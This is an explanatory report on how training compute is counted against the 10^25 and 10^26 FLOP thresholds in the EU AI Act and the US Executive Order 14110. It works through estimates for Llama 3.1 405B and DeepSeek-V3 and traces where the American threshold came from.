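# Counting training FLOP for the compute thresholds in the US executive order and the EU AI Act

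## What a training operation is and why laws count them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The United States and the European Union have both used that number to decide which AI models face extra legal duties. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the US government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the company behind it takes on the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. The EU threshold remains in force, and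 since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine companies that neglect the resulting duties.

Both numbers count work done by chips, as a stand-in for what the finished model can do.

### Operations, totals and speeds

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. In base ten, 0.00602 and 6,020,000 share the digits 602 and differ only in the exponent; chips use base two. One addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

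The legal definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is slightly wider. It covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and the order's thresholds also counted integer operations, so a developer could not have avoided them by training in integers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision containing the EU threshold, mentions only floating-point operations. This difference has mattered little so far because nearly all large-scale training uses floating-point numbers.

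FLOP is a total count of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations at that pace, and ten thousand of them would need 37 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and reach only a share of their peak speed, which engineers call their utilisation.

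The two model thresholds in the US order and both European thresholds are total numbers of operations. The order also set one threshold as a speed, 10^20 operations per second, which applied to computing clusters whether or not anyone had trained a model on them.

The "16-bit" in the A100's rating refers to how much memory each number takes up. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns and eight bits only 256, so 8-bit numbers are much coarser. They are also faster to move, and a chip built for 8-bit arithmetic typically performs about twice as many operations per second in that format as in 16-bit. Developers therefore use 8-bit numbers where the extra rounding doesn't harm the model too much. Neither law adjusts for precision. A multiplication counts as one operation in either format, so training the same model on the same data gives the same total, even if the 8-bit run finishes in half the time.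 A cluster's rated speed, however, is roughly twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

### Where the operations come from

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a list of numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

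Suppose a model has a single parameter, set to 0.5, and should output 3 when the input is 4. In the forward pass, the model multiplies 0.5 by 4 and predicts 2, so the error is 2 − 3 = −1. The backward pass calculates how much the parameter contributed to that error, here by multiplying the error by the input, which gives −4. The training program takes a small fraction of that, say 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error, from 0.5 to 0.7. Given the same input again, the model predicts 2.8, which is closer to 3. Changing the parameter from 0.5 to 0.7 took five operations: three multiplications, one subtraction and one addition.

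Large models repeat this with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. In a standard design, every parameter is used to process every token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is therefore proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and the next section gives the formula.

Developers train models in stages. The first, pre-training, is a very large run on broad data. Post-training follows, and consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring signal rewards good answers. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold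 increase in training compute.

They still recommended counting only pre-training, partly because many developers fine-tune the same model and the total would have to be recalculated each time. The AI Act instead counts more than pre-training. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, defines cumulative training compute to include pre-training, synthetic data generation (the use of a model to produce training data) and fine-tuning. A year later, Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. Between the two papers, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the 1% figure was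 becoming outdated.

### Why regulators chose this quantity

Regulators would ideally measure how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates and capability tests come closer to this than counting training operations does. But both are much harder to obtain, and capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until release.

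A developer can estimate training compute well before training starts, because it follows approximately from the size of the model and the amount of data, which are both settled in advance. This is why the US order could cover "planned" training as well as training under way. The notification rule in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* also relies on early estimates. It gives a provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, two weeks to tell the Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will.

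Training runs with more operations also cost more, because they need more chip time. A high threshold therefore mostly spares universities and small firms and concentrates the paperwork on companies that can afford it. If the threshold stays fixed, this advantage fades as computation gets cheaper and developers with less money can afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler list this as one reason to raise a threshold over time.

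Outsiders can check the figure to some extent, though this is not yet common practice. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code. The US order relied on this when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers' largest training runs. If a developer owns its data centres, no cloud company has these records. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three organisations active in AI policy, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

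Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what models can do. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that describe how a model's average prediction error falls as training compute grows. They predict that average much better than they predict any single ability, such as writing working malware, which can appear earlier or later than the formulas suggest.

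The link between training compute and average error still helps a regulator. Lower error has tended to go with greater ability, and more able models are more useful to anyone who wants to misuse them. They also attract more users, so their failures can affect more people. The link also makes evasion partly self-defeating, because a developer who trims a training run to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

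How strong the link remains is less certain. Erben and colleagues write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, as developers have found gains in synthetic data and in letting models compute for longer when they answer. Better algorithms also produce more capability per operation. Erben and colleagues still call training compute the best proxy available before deployment, but they would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to mark a fixed level of ability. A threshold used this way has to move as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in large training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months.

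Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, and that closer examination, such as capability tests, should generally determine which precautions the developer must take.

### What each threshold triggers

The table lists the five numbers. "Red-team" results are the findings of testers who try to make a model misbehave, and "weights" here means the model's parameters.

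| Threshold | What it applies to | What follows from crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 10^26 operations | Any model | Reports to the federal government on training plans, protection of the weights and red-team results | No force since the revocation of January 2025 |
| US: 10^23 operations | Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | The same reports | No force since the revocation |
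| US: 10^20 operations per second | Computing clusters in a single data centre with fast internal links | Reports on the cluster's existence, location and total computing power | No force since the revocation |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose AI models | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Binding law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
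| EU: 10^23 FLOP | Models that generate language, or images or video from text | Indication that the model is general-purpose; technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Non-binding guidelines on duties that are themselves binding |

The European duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the 10^25 threshold in Article 51. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged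 an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Enforcement has begun with the threshold unchanged. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Reporting triggers and rebuttable presumptions

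A company that crossed the American threshold had to report information to the government, but the order set no safety standard that the model then had to pass. The order was aimed at what it called dual-use foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, whether a company had to report depended only on the operation count. The order gave companies no way to avoid reporting by showing that a model was harmless, and it did not require the government to show that the model was dangerous.

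A rebuttable presumption lets the law infer a fact that is hard to prove from one that is easy to prove, unless the other side shows that the inference is wrong. For example, many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but evidence that the person is alive overturns the presumption. The AI Act infers from the operation count that a model has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies models with such capabilities as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short.

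To rebut the classification, the provider submits arguments with its notification. Under Article 52, these must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

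The Commission's FAQ also allows providers a broader argument than Article 52 seems to. The article refers to a model that presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", which seems to assume that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the Commission's reading, a provider may also argue that its model lacks those capabilities. This matters for models that have passed 10^25 FLOP but are far less capable than the best models, which becomes more common as the best models improve. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which reading is right.

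The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report it under the US order and would have to notify the European Commission under the AI Act. At 3 × 10^25 operations, the US order would have required nothing, while the Act's presumption of systemic risk would apply. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is below both thresholds, but the Commission can still designate it a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision and only with new reasons.

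The European 10^23 figure carries less legal weight than the presumption in Article 51. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from that article, and corresponds to the compute that developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Classification also depends on how broad a model's capabilities are, so a narrow model above the figure may fall outside the general-purpose class, and a broad one below it may fall inside.

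## Estimating one model two ways: Llama 3.1 405B

Developers calculate training compute rather than measure it, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, allows a comparison of the two methods because Meta published the inputs for both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports pre-training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the US one.

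### Six operations per parameter and token

The architecture-based method starts from a single layer of the network. A layer turns one list of numbers into another. It computes each output by multiplying every input by a parameter specific to that input and output, then adding the products. A layer with three inputs and two outputs therefore has 3 × 2 = 6 parameters.

In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to the running total for an output. That makes two operations per parameter, or 12 for this small layer.

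The backward pass consists of two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. The first finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. The chip multiplies the parameter's input by the error at its output and adds the result to a running total for that parameter, which takes another 12 operations. The second finds the error in the outputs of the layer below. The chip multiplies each parameter by the error at its output and adds up the products belonging to each input, which takes 12 more. The one-parameter model in the previous section skipped the second calculation because it had no layer below.

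So each parameter costs two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for every token. Changing the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but only once per batch of tokens. For most of Llama's training a batch held 16 million tokens, so the cost per token is negligible. The total is then:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI training runs, derives the same two-to-one ratio between the backward and forward passes. Chips can carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, and the guide warns that some authors count the pair as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI counts two, as Nvidia does when it rates the speed of its chips.

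Meta started with a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations and ran small experiments to find the best way to divide it between parameters and tokens. The results suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

The formula leaves out most of the cost of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier tokens in the same text. This cost depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token by 16,384 numbers. For each of those numbers, in each layer, comparing a token with one earlier token and drawing information from it takes about four operations in the forward pass, or 12 with the backward pass. A token halfway through a sequence of 8,192 tokens has about 4,096 before it, so attention adds:

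12 × 126 × 16,384 × 4,096 ≈ 1.0 × 10^11 operations

That is 4% on top of the 2.43 × 10^12 operations that the formula gives per token. In a sequence of 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used, attention adds about 67%. But Meta trained on long sequences only near the end, for about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. Erben and colleagues included attention and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula gives.

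There is also a small error in the other direction, because the table that converts tokens into numbers holds about two billion parameters, but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta published the first two already multiplied together, as GPU hours (hours of work by one chip). Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's data sheet for the Llama 3.1 models, gives 30.84 million GPU hours for the 405B model on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold.

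The chips' actual utilisation was 43% when Meta trained on 8,192 of them and 41% when it used 16,384. It fell to 38% in the stage with the longest sequences. The table shows the estimate from applying each figure to the whole run.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, simple formula | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, including attention | As above, plus the cost of comparing tokens | 4.06 × 10^25 |
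| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | As above, with 0.41 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | As above, with 0.43 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

The 41% row is the most representative, and its total is 19% above the simple formula's and 11% above the fuller one's. The two methods are not fully independent, because the hardware estimate already contains an operation count based on the architecture. It uses Meta's figure for model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations the model's design requires per token and divided by the peak speed. If the chips had trained at the stated utilisation for all of those hours, the two totals should have been nearly equal.

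The most likely explanation for the gap is that the hours include time when training had stopped. During one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty hardware. Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At exactly 90%, the estimate would fall from 4.5 × 10^25 to 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the fuller architecture figure. But Meta's figure is a lower bound, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced the run's utilisation by only about 1%. In that case, a difference of roughly a tenth remains unexplained. Post-training could account for a little of it. Erben and colleagues put fine-tuning at about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, around 1% of pre-training, though they had to guess the batch size.

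Using the data sheet's headline total of 39.3 million GPU hours for the 405B model would be a larger mistake. That total covers three models and would give an estimate of 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How closely the methods agree

The two methods agree fairly well for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of two was not unusual. The R² was 0.897, so a straight line fitted through the pairs accounts for about 90% of the variation. But R² can easily be high when models differ enormously in size, so it is a poor guide to whether two estimates for one model will agree. An earlier and smaller comparison by Epoch AI found differences of at most a factor of 1.7.

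These differences don't matter for a model far from a threshold. Every estimate for Llama 3.1 405B falls between 10^25 and 10^26. But if the average difference between the two methods applied, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 by one would be estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, crossing the 10^25 threshold. That difference also exceeds the 30% margin of error the European Commission allows providers.

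Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. An annex to their report specifies the harmonic mean instead, but for Llama both means are 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Averaging works well if one estimate tends to be too high and the other too low. If the difference comes from idle chips, though, the hardware estimate is wrong, and averaging carries part of its error into the result.

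### What each method needs and misses

For the architecture-based method, a developer needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which companies often treat as trade secrets. The token count must include repetitions, since every pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens. Its developer went over them 164 times, for about 10 trillion tokens in all, so using the size of the dataset alone would give a total 164 times too low.

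The formula also covers only the passes that train the model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself, searching many moves ahead before choosing each one. According to Erben and colleagues, generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training passes would miss more than 99% of the operations.

The hardware-based method includes the search, because it ran on the same developer's chips. The method works for any training technique, but the total doesn't show what the chips were doing. If two jobs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much of its utilisation belongs to each. The method also leaves out work done on other people's chips, for example when a developer pays to use another company's model over the internet.

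Utilisation is the least certain input for an outsider. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, so two reasonable guesses can differ threefold. A guess can also be badly wrong, as another model in the European Commission's annex shows. It has one billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 hours to train, and the annex assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the architecture formula, that total would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex.

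The size and chip-hours match those Meta gave for Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to that model with 9 trillion tokens and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the estimate from chip-hours. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 figure that the Commission uses to recognise general-purpose models. Either utilisation was far below 50% or the chips also did other work. Meta trained the model partly to imitate larger Llama models, and running those takes chip time that the formula doesn't count.

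A third option is software that counts operations while a program runs, but Epoch AI tried several such tools and found that most gave wrong totals when the backward pass was included.

Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based method where it has the data, because utilisation is hard to know from outside. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any technique and keeps the model's design confidential. The disagreement mostly reflects who is doing the estimating, since a company that spends millions on chip time will know its own utilisation.

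### DeepSeek-V3 and its active parameters

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, two-thirds more than Llama 3.1 405B. But its pre-training used less than a tenth as much compute.

Llama is a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each token therefore passes through only 37 billion parameters, which are called the active parameters. Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 because it expected training to be more stable.

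DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives very different totals depending on which parameters go into it:

- Active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24
- All parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25

The first total, a third of the EU threshold, is correct. The second is six times the threshold, but an expert that the router doesn't select for a token performs no multiplications for that token in the forward or backward pass. Training changes all 671 billion parameters, but each expert is trained on only a fraction of the tokens.

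The hardware gives an independent check. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in these formats but slower links between chips. It reported that pre-training took less than two months. Running nonstop at their 8-bit peak for 60 days, the chips could have performed only about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the total could not have been 6 × 10^25.

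The Commission's guidelines offer the formula based on total parameters only for dense models, since it would seriously overcount the operations in a mixture-of-experts model. For other designs, the provider has to work out the operations in a full pass and multiply by the number of passes, which also leaves out the idle experts. Erben and colleagues, Epoch AI and *UberWeb* all use active parameters too. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. It is almost the same size as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on slightly more text, but its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of Llama's.

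A developer can thus build a very large model and stay well below 10^25 FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, such designs reduce the cost of training while maintaining a model's capabilities, so a given operation count no longer indicates the same level of capability across designs. DeepSeek-V3 became the base for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### Matching the peak speed to the number format

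DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 in 8-bit numbers, whereas Meta used 16-bit numbers for Llama. The number format affects the hardware formula, because utilisation is a share of the chip's peak speed in a particular format, but it doesn't affect the architecture formula.

During most of Llama's training, each H100 performed about 400 trillion operations per second. That is 41% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, or 20% of its 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high. Either percentage gives the right total if it is used with its own peak. Using Meta's 41% with the 8-bit peak would give 9 × 10^25 operations, twice the correct hardware estimate and not far below the American threshold. The opposite mistake, using the 16-bit peak with a percentage measured against the 8-bit peak, halves the total, so an 8-bit run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations would appear to be under the European threshold.

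Nvidia's specification sheets also list higher speeds for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips parameters that are zero. Epoch AI considers those speeds relevant only to running a finished model, so an estimate of ordinary training should use the lower, dense figure.

If the format changes during training, Erben and colleagues recommend using the matching peak for each phase. If jobs in different formats share the same chips, they would use the peak of the smallest format, which may overstate the total. When a developer doesn't disclose the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one, which can cause large errors for older models. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one chip but didn't state the format. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, says the choice of format could change the result by a factor of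 four.

Some experimental designs go further and change the arithmetic. BitNet stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. But they get that number by comparing energy use, and an addition counts as an operation however little energy it uses. Counting the additions would probably give a much higher number.

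### Models whose makers publish nothing

Most developers don't report their training compute. For many of the largest models, they also don't disclose the number of parameters, tokens or chip-hours, so outsiders have to estimate compute from whatever is public.

One approach is to use typical values in the hardware formula. xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis in July 2024. Erben and colleagues write that training a leading model usually takes two to four months. A run on the whole cluster at 40% utilisation for 100 days would take 3.4 × 10^26 operations. The total would be 1.0 × 10^26 with 60 days and 20% utilisation, and 6.2 × 10^26 with 120 days and 60%. These estimates vary sixfold even though the number and type of chips are known, and they all assume that xAI used the entire cluster for one model.

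Epoch AI also estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would typically have needed. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier. The method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models, so Epoch AI sometimes restricts the comparison. For leading models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

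Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how the efficiency assumption can fail. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. An estimate of its training FLOP from test scores alone would probably have been too low.

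Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to its figures, each standing for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Margin | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | Published figures, or an estimate with only utilisation missing |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | Further details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 either way | Plausible ranges for undisclosed chips and training time |

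OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about its chips and training time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With a factor of 31 either way, the interval runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.8 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American threshold. The true uncertainty about GPT-4's compute may be smaller, since the label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset. Even so, an outsider with an estimate in this group could rarely show that a company had failed to notify the Commission. Under the middle label, an estimate must reach 10^26 for its whole interval to lie above 10^25.

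Little public information exists about the training compute of the newest models. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, from February 2025. In September 2026 the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one. Larger runs may well have taken place since. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run a year after Grok 4 would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But the trend doesn't reliably predict the compute of any single model, particularly as companies have been putting a lot of their compute into experiments instead of one very large run.

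A newer source, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each total covers research, training and running finished models, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

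## The 10^26 threshold in the US executive order

Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than fifteen months, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. Its 10^26 figure is still in use because California and New York put the same number into state laws. The order contains no explanation of why its drafters chose 10^26, so the reasons have to come from testimony, press briefings and later accounts, one of them openly hostile.

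### What section 4.2(b) required

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups: companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or intended to, and owners of large computing clusters. Section 4.2(b) dealt with which models and clusters were large enough. It told the Secretary to define "the set of technical conditions" after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the text in the Federal Register applied the reporting duty to:

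- any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations"
- any model trained with more than 10^23 such operations, "using primarily biological sequence data"

The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, based on speed. All of its thresholds were interim. The Commerce Department proposed its own rule in September 2024 but never finalized it, so the interim thresholds stayed in effect until the order was revoked.

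Section 4.2(b) of the order covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a finished model, but section 4.2(a) requires information about "ongoing or planned" training. The two sections are consistent only if a developer had to report a run that it expected to cross the threshold, which is probably what the drafters meant.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance, the order also required a company to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Under a literal reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Some early coverage suggested that the order required more testing. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after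 the signing, said that developers of models well beyond GPT-4 would have to conduct red-team tests.

Section 4.2(c), which covered cloud companies' foreign customers, applied the 10^26 threshold only to models trained on a cluster that also met the order's speed test. A foreign developer who spread a large run over several slower sites would therefore not have triggered a report under this section, though an American developer who did the same would still have had to file one under section 4.2(b).

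The order based its reporting requirement for developers on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct domestic industry for national defence. Presidents had already stretched the Act, with Trump using it in 2020 to get masks and ventilators made and Biden using it in 2022 for baby formula. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, asked Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, whether it could support the new duties. Blanchard called its use to compel disclosure "very aggressive" and open to challenge in court, but thought a challenge unlikely because nearly all the companies concerned were already cooperating with the government. The legal case for stopping a company from releasing an unsafe model would have been weaker. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagreed and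 told Henshall that the Act was broad enough for the government to block a release or even order a model's deletion, but no court ever had to decide either question.

The reporting duties took effect. *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka) describes a White House announcement that agencies had met every 90-day deadline in the order and that developers of the most powerful systems already had to report to the Commerce Department.

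### Integer operations and assignments

The order gives no reason for counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but a count limited to floating-point operations would have put a training run done in integers at close to zero. Such training was rare in 2023, though researchers were working on it, and developers already ran finished models in 8-bit integers to save time and memory. AI chips multiply both kinds of numbers, and Nvidia rates the H100 at the same speed for both in 8-bit formats.

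Section 3 of the order defines both floating-point and integer operations to include assignments, which store a value. Engineers usually count only one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass. Storing the new total would be a third operation. If the Commerce Department had counted assignments, the 6 in the standard formula would have become 9, and the count for Llama 3.1 405B would have risen from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to 5.7 × 10^25. A model at 7 × 10^25 by the usual method would have crossed the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^26. The text allows this reading, but the department would probably have rejected it, since published estimates leave assignments out.

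CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* also misreported the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, when it is a total number of operations. The order does set a separate speed threshold for computing clusters, but that is 10^20 operations per second, a millionth of the reported figure.

### What the order left undefined

Section 3 defines 33 terms, from "agency" to "watermarking", but "training" is not among them. This matters because developing a model takes more than one run. Suppose a company's final pre-training run takes 9.0 × 10^25 operations, and the company also fine-tunes the model, uses an older model to write some of the training data, and abandons one early run after a software fault:

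| Work counted | Running total (operations) |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 0.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Plus generation of synthetic data, 0.4 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| Plus the abandoned run, 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |

The last row would determine whether the company had to report the model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Counted that way, the company's total is 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would not have to report the model.

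The order's wording suggests a slightly higher figure. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the computing power a model was "trained using" surely includes the fine-tuning operations. It is less clear whether the operations that produce synthetic data count, because they change no parameters. An abandoned run is easier to exclude, at least if the company started again from scratch, since none of that work is in the finished model. If the company instead resumed from a saved copy, the earlier operations helped to train the model and should count. The order doesn't address any of these cases, so a company close to the threshold would have had to ask how to count them.

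The order also did not specify who should report when one company publishes a model's parameters and another trains it further. Understanding AI pointed out that requiring everyone who modifies a model to report would overwhelm small firms and the government with paperwork, while exempting them would give bad actors an easy way around the rule.

The order does not define "primarily" or "biological sequence data" either. A developer could measure the biological share of a mixed dataset by tokens, documents or operations, and the choice could decide whether the threshold was 10^23 or 10^26 operations.

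### Where the number came from

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation testified to a Senate subcommittee. He had earlier worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed security requirements for developers of frontier models and suggested they could start at more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". This is the closest anyone near the drafting has come, on record, to explaining the number.

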